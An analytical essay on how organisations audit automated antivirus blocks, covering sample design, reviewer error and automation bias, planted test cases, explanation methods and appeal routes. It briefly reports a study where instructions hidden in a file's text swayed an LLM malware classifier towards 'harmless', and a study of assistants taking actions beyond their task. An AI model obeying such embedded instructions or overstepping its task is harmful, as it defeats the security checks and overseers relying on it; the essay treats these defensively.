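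Matthew Arthurs's *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail*, published by Insurance Thought Leadership, describes an insurer whose AI raises the number of decisions from 1,000 a week to 5,000. The review team stays the same size, so the share it reviews shrinks, perhaps from 10 per cent to 5. The article is only partly right that this weakens oversight. A sample of 300 gives about equally good an estimate of the error rate whether it comes from 20,000 blocks or 200,000. But with 200,000 blocks a day, an upper bound of 1 per cent on the error rate would allow 2,000 wrong blocks a day instead of 200, and the chance that anyone looks at the payroll clerk's block would fall from 1.5 per cent to 0.15 per cent.

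### When reviewers are wrong more often than the software

These calculations assume that reviewers recognise a mistake when they see one. If reviewers made errors at the same rates as the experts in Aonzo and colleagues' game, they would report about 47 mistakes among 300 blocks, and only one would be real. They would estimate the software's error rate at nearly 16 per cent, when the true rate is 0.5 per cent.

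Subtracting the reviewers' expected errors doesn't solve this, because the deployer would have to know the reviewers' error rate to within a fraction of a percentage point. Reviewers with better tools than the game allowed would make fewer errors, but even if they wrongly cleared only 2 per cent of the malware, they would report six mistakes that weren't mistakes alongside one or two real ones.

A colleague therefore has to take a slower look at each reported mistake. The delay helps, because by the next day other vendors may have classified the file, and the payroll program's supplier can confirm whether it issued the update. But spending half an hour on each of 47 files adds nearly 24 hours to the original 15. This second check also misses mistakes that the first reviewer took for correct blocks, so the colleague should check a small random sample of the blocks judged correct.

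Reviewers must also decide how thorough to be. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this with an AI reviewer that checked drafts by looking up lines in companies' financial statements. With no look-ups it caught none of the planted defects. With one it caught 32 per cent, with three 48 per cent, and with nine all of them. Nine look-ups spread over nine defective drafts would catch about three defects on average, while nine look-ups on one draft would catch one. Quick checks on many cases find more errors for the same effort, but they understate the error rate because they miss many errors. The experiment covered one model and 25 defective drafts at each level of effort, and does not directly show how people would perform. Security teams face the same choice and might reasonably use quick checks to find faulty rules and thorough ones to estimate the error rate.

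### Rare mistakes on important machines

A random sample is as likely to include a blocked game on a laptop as a blocked program on the payroll server. If 10 of the day's 20,000 blocks are on critical servers, a random sample of 300 has only a 14 per cent chance of including any of them. Reviewing all 10 takes half an hour. The deployer should therefore divide the blocks into groups, called strata, and decide separately how many to review in each. The results in this example are invented.

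| Group | Blocks | Reviewed | Mistakes found | Estimated mistakes in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On critical servers | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Signed files, or files long in use | 190 | 95 | 10 | 20 |
| Scores just above the threshold | 1,800 | 90 | 2 | 40 |
| Everything else | 18,000 | 105 | 0 | 0 |

The reviewers found 13 mistakes in 300 blocks, or 4.3 per cent, but they sampled more heavily where mistakes were likely. Scaling up each group separately gives an estimated 61 mistakes in 20,000 blocks, or about 0.3 per cent. This estimate is uncertain because they reviewed only 105 ordinary blocks. They found no mistakes among those, but there could still be as many as 500 in the whole group.

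Reviewers should put blocks that users complained about, or that an administrator reversed, in another group and examine all of them. This takes little effort and will find mistakes, but it is a poor way to estimate how many there are, because many people will give up on a blocked program without complaining.

The numbers in each group should change with circumstances. Insurance Thought Leadership recommends a baseline level of review that rises automatically after a model change, a jump in complaints or overrides, or a new use of the system. It also says an organisation that reduces review because a system has done well should be able to produce evidence of this. According to the article, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) still regards the right frequency of monitoring as an open question.

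### Looking for missed threats

None of this finds malware that the software allowed. If the 9.98 million files it allows each day included 1,000 pieces of malware, a random sample of 300 would have about a 3 per cent chance of containing even one. For a 95 per cent chance, reviewers would have to check about 30,000 files, which would take about 1,500 hours. The figure of 1,000 is a low assumption, because at the catch rates in the Oak Ridge test there would be more than 10,000.

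Reviewers can improve the odds by concentrating on suspicious files, such as unsigned programs that arrived by email and are new to the company. If 20,000 files a day fit that description and 500 of them are malware, 300 reviews would include seven or eight of the malicious files. Reviewers should still sample some of the other files, or they will never learn about malware that arrives in ways they did not expect.

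*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) offers some support for this from a very different field. It simulates reviews in the main US food-assistance programme, and compares checking only the cases an AI system flags with combining those checks and ordinary review. When the AI detected fewer errors than the study's main assumption, 17 jurisdictions reached the target with AI-only review and 25 with the combination. Even when the AI detected every error of the kinds it was assumed able to detect, the figures were 21 and 27, because AI-only review still missed the other kinds. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions, but AI-only review would also miss the kinds of malware that the AI cannot detect.

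Checking decisions against later evidence takes less work than sampling them. When a vendor identifies new malware, the deployer can search its records for the file's hash. After a confirmed attack, investigators can trace it back to the file that started it. Both methods find only malware that somebody eventually noticed, so the count of threats that got through in a given month is a minimum, and it keeps rising in later months as more are discovered.

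A deployer can estimate how many cases its software missed, including those nobody noticed, by comparing two independent searches, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose the software caught 600 pieces of malware in a batch of incoming files, and a separate team searched the same batch and found 100, of which the software had caught 60. If those 100 are typical of the malware in the batch, the software caught about 60 per cent of it, so the batch contained about 1,000 pieces and the software missed about 400. But if the team mostly finds obvious malware, which the software also catches, the overlap might be 80 instead of 60. The estimated total would then fall to 750 (600 ÷ 0.8) and the estimated number missed to 150, even though the software had not changed.

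In both cases, the estimated total is the number of files the software caught times the number the team caught, divided by the number both caught: 600 × 100 / 60 = 1,000, and 600 × 100 / 80 = 750. The method therefore works only if the two searches don't tend to miss the same files.

### Whether the reviewer misses the same cases

Ghanem's ratio for comparing two detectors, the coincident-failure ratio, measures that tendency and also works for human reviewers:

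ρ = P_esc / (P_emit × P_miss)

P_emit is how often the system makes an error. P_miss is how often the reviewer misses errors that somebody planted independently of the system. P_esc is how often the system makes an error and the reviewer misses it. If the system and the reviewer fail independently, P_esc equals P_emit × P_miss, and ρ is 1.

Suppose the software judges 1,000 files whose correct verdicts are known and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer who checks its verdicts misses 23 of those 50 errors, and 30 of another 100 that were planted.

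- P_emit = 50 / 1,000 = 0.05
- P_miss = 30 / 100 = 0.30
- P_esc = 23 / 1,000 = 0.023
- ρ = 0.023 / (0.05 × 0.30) ≈ 1.5

In 1,000 files, 23 errors get past both the software and the reviewer. An owner who assumed that the two miss errors independently would expect 15.

This can happen even if the reviewer never copies the software, because some files are hard for everyone. Say that half the files are easy and half are hard. The software gets 1 per cent of the easy ones and 9 per cent of the hard ones wrong, and the reviewer misses 10 per cent of errors on easy files and 50 per cent on hard ones. The averages are still 5 and 30 per cent, but the errors that escape both are concentrated in the hard files:

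0.5 × (0.01 × 0.10) + 0.5 × (0.09 × 0.50) = 0.023

Ghanem takes this model from Eckhardt and Lee, who used it in 1985 to explain why separately written programs fail on the same inputs. The difference between 0.023 and 0.015 is the covariance of the two error rates. He predicts that the ratio will be higher when reviewers see the machine's verdict before deciding, but has not measured it.

Estimating the ratio precisely takes a lot of data. With the counts above, its 95 per cent range runs from about 1.0 to 2.3, so the reviewer might be almost independent of the software. The planted errors also have to be as hard to catch as the real ones, since easy ones make the ratio look worse than it is. Ghanem wants a separate ratio for each type of error and new measurements after every model change. He would keep the test files secret and replace them regularly, because attackers could otherwise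 tune their malware to them. A perfect ratio doesn't show that a reviewer is good, since someone who misses 90 per cent of everything would also score 1.

### How people review a machine's work

Research on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine, helps predict how well reviewers will perform. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they overlook a problem the machine did not flag. An analyst makes the first kind of error by endorsing a wrong block because the software called the file malware, and the second by never questioning a harmful file that the software allowed.

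*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. The wrong suggestions reduced the share of correct ratings from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones.

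Other studies found much less automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public and found automation bias of 9.0 per cent in one sample and 3.9 per cent in the other. It could not test errors of omission. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers, who had no stake in the task and good reason to hurry. The evidence for automation bias was much weaker among experts doing tasks from their own jobs, whose position is closer to that of a security analyst.

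The effort a correction takes also affects whether reviewers make it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions on an annotation task and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. A deployer that makes reviewers fill in a long form to report a mistake, but lets them confirm a block with one click, should expect fewer reports of mistakes.

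These experiments were mostly short. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,429 reviews over seven months by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. From the first half of each person's reviews to the second, the approval rate rose from 30.1 to 36.8 per cent and the rate of requests for changes halved. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22 per cent from the first tenth of their reviews to the last. Approval of code written by people fell over the same period in the same projects, so the reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient towards all code.

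The AI agents may have improved, which would justify approving more of their code. Yu and colleagues cannot rule this out because they did not measure code quality directly, but they think the drop in comments suggests that reviewers were approving code out of habit. The median time between submission and review also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because code waited longer in a queue, though anyone monitoring reviewers could mistake the increase for greater care.

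*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on security work. Two of the researchers worked as analysts in a university's security operations centre for about 14 months and built an AI assistant that investigates alerts and drafts reports. Analysts could choose whether to use it. When they did, its output went into their closing report in more than 90 per cent of cases, and the heaviest users saved an estimated 30 to 50 per cent of their time. Banstola and colleagues attribute this mainly to how easily analysts could verify the evidence. That is plausible, but analysts who accepted the reports uncritically would also have reused them often.

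Machine help can also make reviewers more accurate. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checking whether court cases met legal requirements were 5.3 percentage points more accurate with an AI assistant that cited its evidence, and took over 25 per cent less time. It is therefore better for reviewers to see the machine's judgement after recording their own than to see no machine output at all. *Trusting the Tool* lists this order among the methods known to reduce over-reliance.

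If the queue contains only blocked files, the reviewer knows the software's verdict on each one before opening it. To hide the verdict, the deployer would have to mix in allowed files without showing which are which. Adding 300 allowed files would double the work to 30 hours, but those reviews would also count towards the search for missed threats.

### Three months of reviewing AI conversations

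Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, studied what this kind of job is like over time. Eight university tutors reviewed conversations between 159 statistics students and an AI learning assistant, and each had to comment on at least five a week. They could not have followed all 2,493 interactions live, so they read the logs afterwards.

The tutors found the workload manageable but the work repetitive, and they could not tell whether their comments made any difference. The researchers used the comments to change the assistant's instructions only once, in the ninth week. A security team could avoid this uncertainty fairly easily by telling reviewers which rules it changed because of their findings.

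The tutors also lacked a common standard. One noticed that the same thing had looked like a problem in one chat and like the opposite in another. Faas and colleagues conclude that somebody in charge has to decide what the assistant ought to do, because no interface can settle it. Malware reviewers usually have a clearer standard. But a remote-control program may be a technician's normal tool or an intruder's way in, and two analysts without a policy to follow may reasonably disagree about whether the security software should have blocked it.

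In the ninth week, the researchers also added a filter that let tutors choose which conversations to review. The tutors liked it, and it made the work more interesting. But letting reviewers choose cases would bias an estimate of the error rate, because interesting cases aren't typical. A deployer could assign most of the sample at random and leave reviewers some time to choose their own cases. The researchers measured the tutors' experience, not how many errors they caught, so the study doesn't show whether bored reviewers miss more.

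### Testing the reviewers

The most direct way to find out what reviewers miss is to plant cases with known answers. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes this for people who approve an AI agent's actions. The tester inserts proposals that are materially wrong, and the system blocks them from taking effect even if the person approves them. The test is simpler when review happens after decisions take effect, because the tester only has to add a record to the queue. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted mistakes, her true catch rate is probably between 36 and 81 per cent. Twenty cases are enough to identify a reviewer who has stopped checking, but too few to rank two conscientious ones.

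Planted cases may also help reviewers notice real mistakes, which can be missed because they are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When only 10 per cent were cancerous, the students missed an average of 51.1 per cent of the cancerous cells. Taking a majority vote among seven students increased the share missed, because a vote will usually miss a case that most people miss. Mistaken blocks are far rarer than 10 per cent, so asking several analysts to vote may not help.

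Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment on a medical image-labelling platform that mixes in test images and tells people afterwards whether they labelled them correctly. Throughout the experiment, 20 per cent of the real images were cancerous, but the share among the test images was either 20 or 50 per cent. People missed fewer cancerous cells when half the test images were cancerous, and also when they gave a probability instead of a yes or no. A deployer could try the same with 30 planted blocks a day, half of them mistaken, which would take 90 minutes to review. Reviewers might then also call more correct blocks mistaken, which is another reason for a colleague to check what they report.

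Ghanem lists conditions for effective review and a way to measure each. All of the measures can mislead.

| Condition | Measure | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Planted errors caught without the machine's help | Planted errors may be easier than real ones |
| Time | Typical review time against time available, and length of the queue | A case can stay open while nobody reads it |
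| Information | Missing fields in decision records | Reviewers may not read a complete record |
| Judgement before verdict | Share of decisions with an earlier judgement on record | A queue of blocked files gives the verdict away |
| Vigilance | Planted errors caught over time, and overrides against the machine's known error rate | Reviewers may learn to spot planted cases |
| Independence | Reporting lines and conflicts of interest | Separate teams may rely on the same detector |

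He also asks for a tested way to halt the system. To keep reviewers competent, he recommends that they regularly practise without the machine, since people who only check its work may lose the ability to do it themselves.

### Does a sample catch more than approving everything?

Ghanem predicts that, at high volume, auditing a sample catches more errors than approving every action. He has not tested this prediction, although in one passage he states it as a fact.

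Sampling catches few mistakes. A sample of 300 contains on average 1.5 of the day's 100 mistaken blocks, and an expert from the game would recognise about one. People who had to approve every block and noticed only 10 per cent of the mistakes would catch ten, but they would need 1,000 hours at three minutes a block. In the 15 hours that the sample takes, they would have 2.7 seconds for each block and might do little better than chance. Rejecting 1 per cent of blocks at random would also catch one mistake a day, but it would release about 200 pieces of malware.

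Sampling looks much more effective when mistakes have a common cause. If one faulty rule makes 50 of the 100 mistakes, a sample of 300 has a 53 per cent chance each day of including at least one of them. A reviewer who recognises the mistake and has the rule corrected prevents 50 mistakes a day from then on. People who approve every block could trace causes too, but 2.7 seconds is too little time to do so. The prediction is therefore most plausible for a deployer that follows up what its reviewers find, because a sampled audit catches very few mistakes if nobody changes the rules.

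No published experiment appears to have compared approving actions beforehand with reviewing them afterwards. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) measured only approval. In it, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the task required. Those who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent of the seven. Because they made only 18 decisions, fatigue from high volume can't be the whole explanation for what they let through. People who set rules in advance blocked even less, mainly because they told the assistant to ask them and then said yes.

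*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) found in a simulation that sending every action to a reviewer let more dangerous actions through than sending only some of them. The simulation relied on an assumption about how quickly reviewers tire.

A fair test of approval against auditing would give two groups of analysts the same hours and the same stream of automated blocks, including some planted mistakes. One group would approve each block before it took effect, and the other would audit samples afterward and correct the rules. The experimenters would gradually raise the volume and record both how many mistakes each group caught and how long each mistake lasted. Duration matters because approval can stop a mistaken block before it interrupts someone's work, such as a payroll clerk's, while an audit finds it only afterward.

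### Audits by outsiders

The team that runs the software has an interest in finding few mistakes, particularly if its own manager set the threshold. Ghanem wants reviewers to be independent of the team that builds or operates the model. An auditor from outside the company is more independent, provided the company doesn't choose what the auditor sees. The auditor should draw the sample at random after the company has deposited that day's final log hash, so that nobody can alter the selected records undetected. The auditor should also re-examine some cases that the company's reviewers have judged, to test the reviewers as well as the software.

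The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, a body of US state regulators, says its members may request an insurer's list of AI systems, the measurements and thresholds it uses for oversight, and its records of testing and auditing, according to an article in Insurance Thought Leadership. Twelve states were trying out a tool for collecting this information in March 2026. The article argues that auditors should examine the whole system of control, including who had authority over each type of decision and what happened when performance fell outside the agreed limits.

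Such documents would show whether a deployer followed its procedures, but a deployer could follow them all and still block the wrong files. An auditor of automated blocking should therefore judge a few hundred files itself. It will probably use another vendor's detector to help, and that detector may miss the same malware as the deployer's. The auditor should publish its own results on planted cases so that people relying on the audit can estimate how much it missed.

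## Explaining a decision and letting those affected challenge it

In the running example, a random review of 300 blocks has only a 1.5 per cent chance of including the one that affected the payroll clerk. The mistake will probably be found only if she challenges it, and to do that she has to know what the software blocked and whom to ask. Whoever considers her challenge also needs to know why the software classified the program as malware.

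### What four people need to know

| Person | What they have to decide | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Whether to release the program | Evidence that takes minutes to check, such as where the file came from and what it did in a sandbox |
| Clerk | Whether to wait, complain or pay people another way | What the software blocked, who can release it and how long that usually takes |
| Program's developer | Whether to change the program or dispute the verdict | The file's hash, the name and version of the detection, and any cause the developer can remove |
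| Auditor | Whether the software followed its settings, and whether those were justified | The full decision record, and results for many similar files |

An explanation that suits one of these people can be useless to another. The clerk can't use a measurement of how the program's code is compressed, and an auditor can't check a threshold from a friendly summary.

Analysts also differ in the explanations they want. *Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 248 people who work in security operations centres and interviewed 24. Those who sort incoming alerts wanted a short summary and a next step, while those who investigate the hardest cases wanted details of the model. Interviewees rarely mentioned that, while handling a live alert, they used charts of how much each feature contributed to the model's output. They often wanted information about their own organisation,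 which current tools tend to leave out. In the payroll case, the most useful fact was that the IT department had approved the update, which no analysis of the file would have revealed.

### One score and four explanations

Suppose a small company sells a program that prints shipping labels, and an antivirus model scores the new version. The model starts at −4 and adds points for each suspicious trait.

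| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Starting value | −4 |
| No digital signature | +1.5 |
| Packed code (compressed or scrambled, so that it is hard to read without running it) | +2 |
| Rare among the vendor's customers | +2.5 |
| Changes the computer's startup settings | +1 |
| Total | 3 |

A standard formula, the logistic function, turns the total into a probability that the file is malware:

1 / (1 + e^(−3)) ≈ 0.95

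The blocking threshold is 90 per cent, so the software blocks the file. Without the 2.5 points for rarity, the total would be 0.5 and the probability about 62 per cent, so the file would be allowed to run.

A matched-rule reason names the rule that triggered the block. If the file's hash is on a list of known malware, the match is the whole reason, and anyone with the list can check it. Here the only rule is "block anything above 90 per cent", which is no use to the developer. A rule's name can also mislead, as the Trojan label on DigiCert's certificates did.

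A feature attribution divides the score among the traits. For this model, the table of points already does that, and rarity gets the largest share.

A counterfactual describes a change that would have altered the outcome, for example "the software would have allowed this file if it were more common". Changing any of the other three traits would also have let the file through. A signature would have brought the probability down to 82 per cent, unpacked code to 73 per cent, and leaving the startup settings alone to 88 per cent. All four counterfactuals are correct, so whoever writes the explanation has to choose one. An explanation for the developer should mention the signature, because the developer can sign the program this week but can't make it popular. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* considers counterfactuals particularly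 suitable for security teams because they suggest what to investigate. An analyst who learns that the software would have allowed a more common file can check whether the program is rare only because it came out yesterday.

A language model could turn the result into prose: "This rare, unsigned program hides its code and starts with Windows, as malware that steals passwords often does." The traits come from the score, but the score contains nothing about passwords. A reader who sees only the sentence can't tell which part the language model added.

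The points in these explanations reflect how often each trait appeared in malware the vendor had already collected, so they don't prove that the program is harmful. The label company may have packed its code to prevent copying, and the program may start with Windows so that the printer is ready. If the model's probabilities are accurate on average, one in 20 files with this score is harmless. The proportion could be much higher among new programs from small companies, and the model can't adjust for that.

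An analyst can also mistakenly count the traits twice. Suppose she sees a score of 95 per cent and then reads that the file is unsigned and packed. This should not make her more confident, because those traits produced the score. To confirm or overturn the verdict, she needs information the model did not use, such as the developer's confirmation that it issued the file.

### Testing whether explanations are faithful and stable

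*MARS* (2026), a paper on scoring malware with language models, defines an explanation as faithful to the extent that it reflects the process that produced the prediction. *Security through the Eyes of AI* (2025) uses "stability" to mean how similar the explanations are when the same method explains the same model. The label program's attribution is both faithful and stable because the model only adds up points. Many commercial detectors combine large numbers of decision trees or use neural networks, and no such table exists for them.

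The most widely used substitute is SHAP. It measures how much the score changes when each feature is added to those already included, and averages this over every possible order. To leave a feature out, SHAP replaces its value, usually with values from a set of background files, so the result depends on which files somebody chose.

The label program shows how much this matters. In a model that adds up points for independent traits, each trait's attribution equals its points multiplied by the share of background files that lack it. The shares below are invented.

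| Trait | Points | Ordinary programs with the trait | Attribution | Malware with the trait | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No signature | 1.5 | 40% | 0.9 | 90% | 0.15 |
| Packed code | 2 | 10% | 1.8 | 80% | 0.4 |
| Rare | 2.5 | 20% | 2.0 | 90% | 0.25 |
| Startup settings | 1 | 10% | 0.9 | 50% | 0.5 |

The main reason for the file's score is rarity when the vendor compares it with ordinary programs, and the startup settings when the vendor compares it with malware. Both calculations are right, but a developer who receives only the top reason won't know which comparison the vendor made.

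*Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (Mohseni, Raff and Gaur, 2026) identifies deeper problems. The features of a program file are not independent, since packing a program changes many of them at once. One version of SHAP does not account for this and can score combinations of features that no real program would have. Conditional SHAP does, but it can give credit to features the model never uses. If m features carry the same information and the model uses only one, conditional SHAP gives each 1/m of the credit.

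Suppose the label program's file description also included the date when the vendor first saw it, and this date always gave the same information as rarity but the model ignored it. With ordinary programs as the baseline, conditional SHAP would split rarity's 2.0 equally, giving 1.0 each to rarity and the date, and packed code would become the main reason. Mohseni and colleagues also prove that the credit for an unused feature can change sign when the data change. The same trait could then appear to count against a program one year and in its favour the next, although the model had not changed.

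The researchers tested the first of these effects by adding exact copies of features to a public dataset of Windows programs. With one type of detector, 20 original features lost 49.5 per cent of their credit, close to the predicted half. With another type, the results were erratic: some groups of features lost over 80 per cent of their credit, while others gained credit. The detectors stayed equally accurate throughout. The paper describes the detectors as fixed but also discusses which copies entered their decision trees, which suggests that the researchers retrained them. If so, the detectors did use some of the copies, and crediting those copies was correct. Even then, a developer could receive different reasons for the same block from two equally accurate detectors.

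A faithful explanation may reveal that a model relies on poor evidence. Mohammed and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond the Wrapper*, trained a neural network to recognise malware, approximated it with a small decision tree that people can read, and then examined the important features by hand. Between 85 and 90 per cent were traces of packing, file metadata or fragments of text rather than signs of malicious behaviour. Their main dataset contained no unpacked malware, which would make any model more likely to rely on packing. But such features still dominated when every harmless file was packed too. An auditor could use a finding like this to question the whole detector, which is probably a better use of attributions than justifying a single decision to block a file.

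A language model's written explanation can leave out factors that influenced its answer. *MARS* cites work by Turpin and colleagues in which this happened. In *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* (2026), rewording the question changed an average of 26 per cent of one language model's verdicts. An explanation of such a verdict would presumably describe the file and not mention the wording of the question.

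*AsmRAG* (2026) instead tests whether the program's code supports the explanation's claims. Of 2,148 claims in 500 explanations, 91.1 per cent were fully supported and 2.6 per cent unsupported. With about 56 unsupported claims, as many as one explanation in nine may have contained one. A language model did most of the judging, though it largely agreed with a human expert on a sample of 200 claims. Claims about low-level details were almost always right. The errors clustered in claims about what the program does, such as how it contacts its controller, and this behaviour matters most to an analyst deciding whether to release a file.

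Stability can also be misleading. *Malaika* (2026), which describes a system that writes malware reports, points out that a system can appear stable because it consistently leaves behaviour out.

*MARS* offers a partial solution. Its language model records claims about the file, each with a category and a severity, and a fixed formula outside the model computes the score from them. Anyone who has the claims can repeat the calculation, so the explanation of the score is faithful. But the claims can still be wrong, and they may differ if the model examines the file again. *EGAMA-RC* (2026) proposes treating such differences as a warning and routing files with unstable explanations separately. A deployer could send those files to an analyst if there were few enough to review.

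### Whether explanations help analysts decide

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) defines the practical value of an explanation as the difference in people's accuracy with and without it. Security researchers have rarely measured this.

In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2026) asked twelve analysts and twelve graduate students to judge 16 alerts each, with a recommendation from an AI system and one of four kinds of explanation.

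| Explanation | Correct judgements | Average time per alert | Trust score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence level only | 65% | 18.4 seconds | 54.2 |
| Written reason | 71% | 16.7 seconds | 62.7 |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 seconds | 71.4 |
| Confidence level, with a written reason on request | 82% | 19.1 seconds | 77.9 |

The study did not test alerts with no explanation at all, but a confidence level alone explains little, so the results are some evidence that giving reasons helps. The evidence is weak, because each percentage is based on 96 judgements and the best and worst results differ by only about 16 judgements. Rajhans also works for Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products. The paper's "trust calibration" score measures how much people trusted the system, not whether it deserved their trust. Novices tended to trust the written reasons too much.

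In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) asked 58 people to identify either phishing emails or attacks in network data. Participants had help from a chatbot that explained its answers, either at first or later. Those who worked on the network data, none of them professional analysts, caught 59 per cent of the attacks alone and 75 per cent with the chatbot. They all worked alone first, so practice may account for part of the improvement. Across both tasks, people corrected 28 wrong answers after consulting the chatbot and abandoned eight right ones.

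For the emails, the odds that people followed the chatbot's advice were almost five times as high when it sounded certain, based on the reported coefficient of 1.57. A vendor could therefore make its explanations more persuasive just by removing words like "probably".

Other research suggests that confidence is a poor measure of success. The analysts Rastogi and colleagues studied would accept less accurate output if the explanation seemed relevant and cited evidence. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) discusses an experiment in which people treated the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. When the AI was wrong, they did best with the kinds of explanation they liked and trusted least. A deployer that asks its analysts which format they prefer could easily choose the wrong one.

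Results from actual workplaces are scarce and not very encouraging. *SoK* (2022), a review of explainable machine learning in security, cites a pilot that Nyre-Yu and colleagues ran in cybersecurity operations. Analysts made little use of the explanation tools, and their decisions were no more accurate. Those tools are several years old, and newer ones may be better. But longer explanations have drawbacks too. University at Buffalo's *AI in cybersecurity shifts the burden from alerts to explanations* describes analysts who now see fewer cases but must read dense supporting material for each. Banstola and colleagues cite a study of 18 analysts and 50 real incidents in which summaries written by a language model alone often omitted critical details or got facts wrong. Summaries that analysts wrote with the model's help could save effort and were easier to read.

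*Trusting the Tool* helps explain these mixed results. Explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the machine's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. An analyst can check "the developer's website lists this hash" in a few seconds, but she can't easily check "the file's byte pattern is unusual", so she has to believe it or ignore it.

A deployer can measure how explanations affect its own staff with the planted cases it already uses to test reviewers. It would show explanations on a random half of those cases and compare how many mistaken blocks staff recognise in each half.

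### What to keep from attackers

Both the label company and malware writers would like to see the full table of points. A threshold of 90 per cent corresponds to a total of about 2.2, so anyone with the table would know that removing any one of the four traits is enough to get the file through. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) cites work from 2021 on a less obvious danger, that attackers could use explanations to guide how they poison a classifier's training data.

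Details of how a system uses a language model can be equally sensitive. In *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection*, instructions and claims of legitimacy hidden in a file's text shifted 70.5 per cent of one model's malware verdicts towards harmless, but shifted only 11 per cent of its answers to narrow questions about the file.

Hiding the verdict from a developer achieves almost nothing, because attackers can easily get it themselves. An attacker can buy the antivirus program and try files on it. text/plain's *Security Software False Positives* (2026), a personal blog post by a Microsoft employee who works on Defender, points out that anyone can also check a file against most antivirus engines for free on a website called VirusTotal. Hiding the points and the threshold is more useful because it forces attackers to experiment, which takes time and may alert the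 vendor.

Some reasons are safe to disclose because acting on them is good for everyone. Microsoft publicly advises developers to sign their files and build a good reputation for their certificate. An attacker can read the same advice, but has to obtain a certificate, and signing malware will damage that certificate's reputation. This deters attackers but doesn't always stop them, as the DigiCert case showed.

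A vendor can therefore give different people different amounts of detail. The clerk needs no technical reasons. A developer who has proved that the program is theirs should receive the name and version of the detection and the traits they can change, but not the points. The analyst needs whatever evidence bears on releasing the file. Under a duty of confidentiality, the auditor should see everything, including a record of what the vendor withheld from the developer and why. Otherwise a vendor could use security as an excuse to hide a bad rule. Legal rights to an explanation may require more disclosure in some cases.

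### From the notice to the correction

People cannot challenge a block if they mistake it for a fault in the program. They may also complain to the wrong organisation because, as text/plain explains, different kinds of block can look alike. The antivirus software may have judged the file malicious, or a separate feature may be warning that the file is uncommon, which the user can often bypass. Or the user's company may have forbidden the program, in which case the antivirus vendor has made no mistake and can't help.

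A good notice to the clerk might read: "At 9:00 the antivirus software blocked an update to the payroll program because it classified the file as malicious. To challenge this, call the security desk and quote case 7731. Most callers get a decision within an hour." She can then decide whether to wait.

The analyst's first job is to decide whether to release the file. According to text/plain, users can usually allow a file themselves, but a company may want an analyst to decide, because people who have been tricked into opening malware also believe it is harmless. Microsoft advises security teams to classify the alert, review what the software did, define any exclusions, submit the file for analysis and adjust their settings. The analyst should make the exclusion as narrow as possible, for example by exempting the file's hash rather than its whole folder.

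Releasing the file locally solves the clerk's immediate problem, but it doesn't help other companies with the same program unless someone persuades the vendor. Microsoft has a form with fields for the detection name, the definitions version, the number of affected devices and the effect on the business. People have to sign in to use it, and enterprise customers with a support entitlement can give their submissions higher priority.

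This is a reasonable service to sell, but it puts small developers at a disadvantage. The label program might have 2,000 users in 2,000 small shops, none of them entitled to the service. A vendor could also rank disputes by how many machines blocked the file, which it can often count from its own records.

Microsoft's *Software developer FAQ* describes the procedure for developers. They submit the file, wait for a final determination and, if they disagree with it, use the contact form provided with the result. Microsoft then investigates further "if necessary". The FAQ sets no deadline for any of these steps.

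Customers of Defender for Office 365, which protects email, have a more developed appeal process. A security team can dispute a verdict, attach evidence and receive progress updates while Microsoft's threat researchers review the case. According to itelio's *(Updated) Microsoft Defender for Office 365*, Microsoft planned to introduce this option worldwide between late August and late September 2025.

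In both procedures, the company that reached the verdict also decides the challenge to it, so in Bovens's terms the actor and the forum are the same organisation. The vendor could make the review somewhat more independent by giving it to a researcher who had no part in the first verdict. A developer who still disagrees may have to consider going to court.

How a vendor defines a false positive also determines who can complain. *Report False Detection*, from another security vendor, OPSWAT, counts a harmless file as a false positive if the product rated it "malicious" or "likely malicious", but not "suspicious". That makes sense if "suspicious" only means that a person should check the file. But if a customer automatically blocks suspicious files, the developer of a harmless one can lose that customer without the vendor acknowledging an error.

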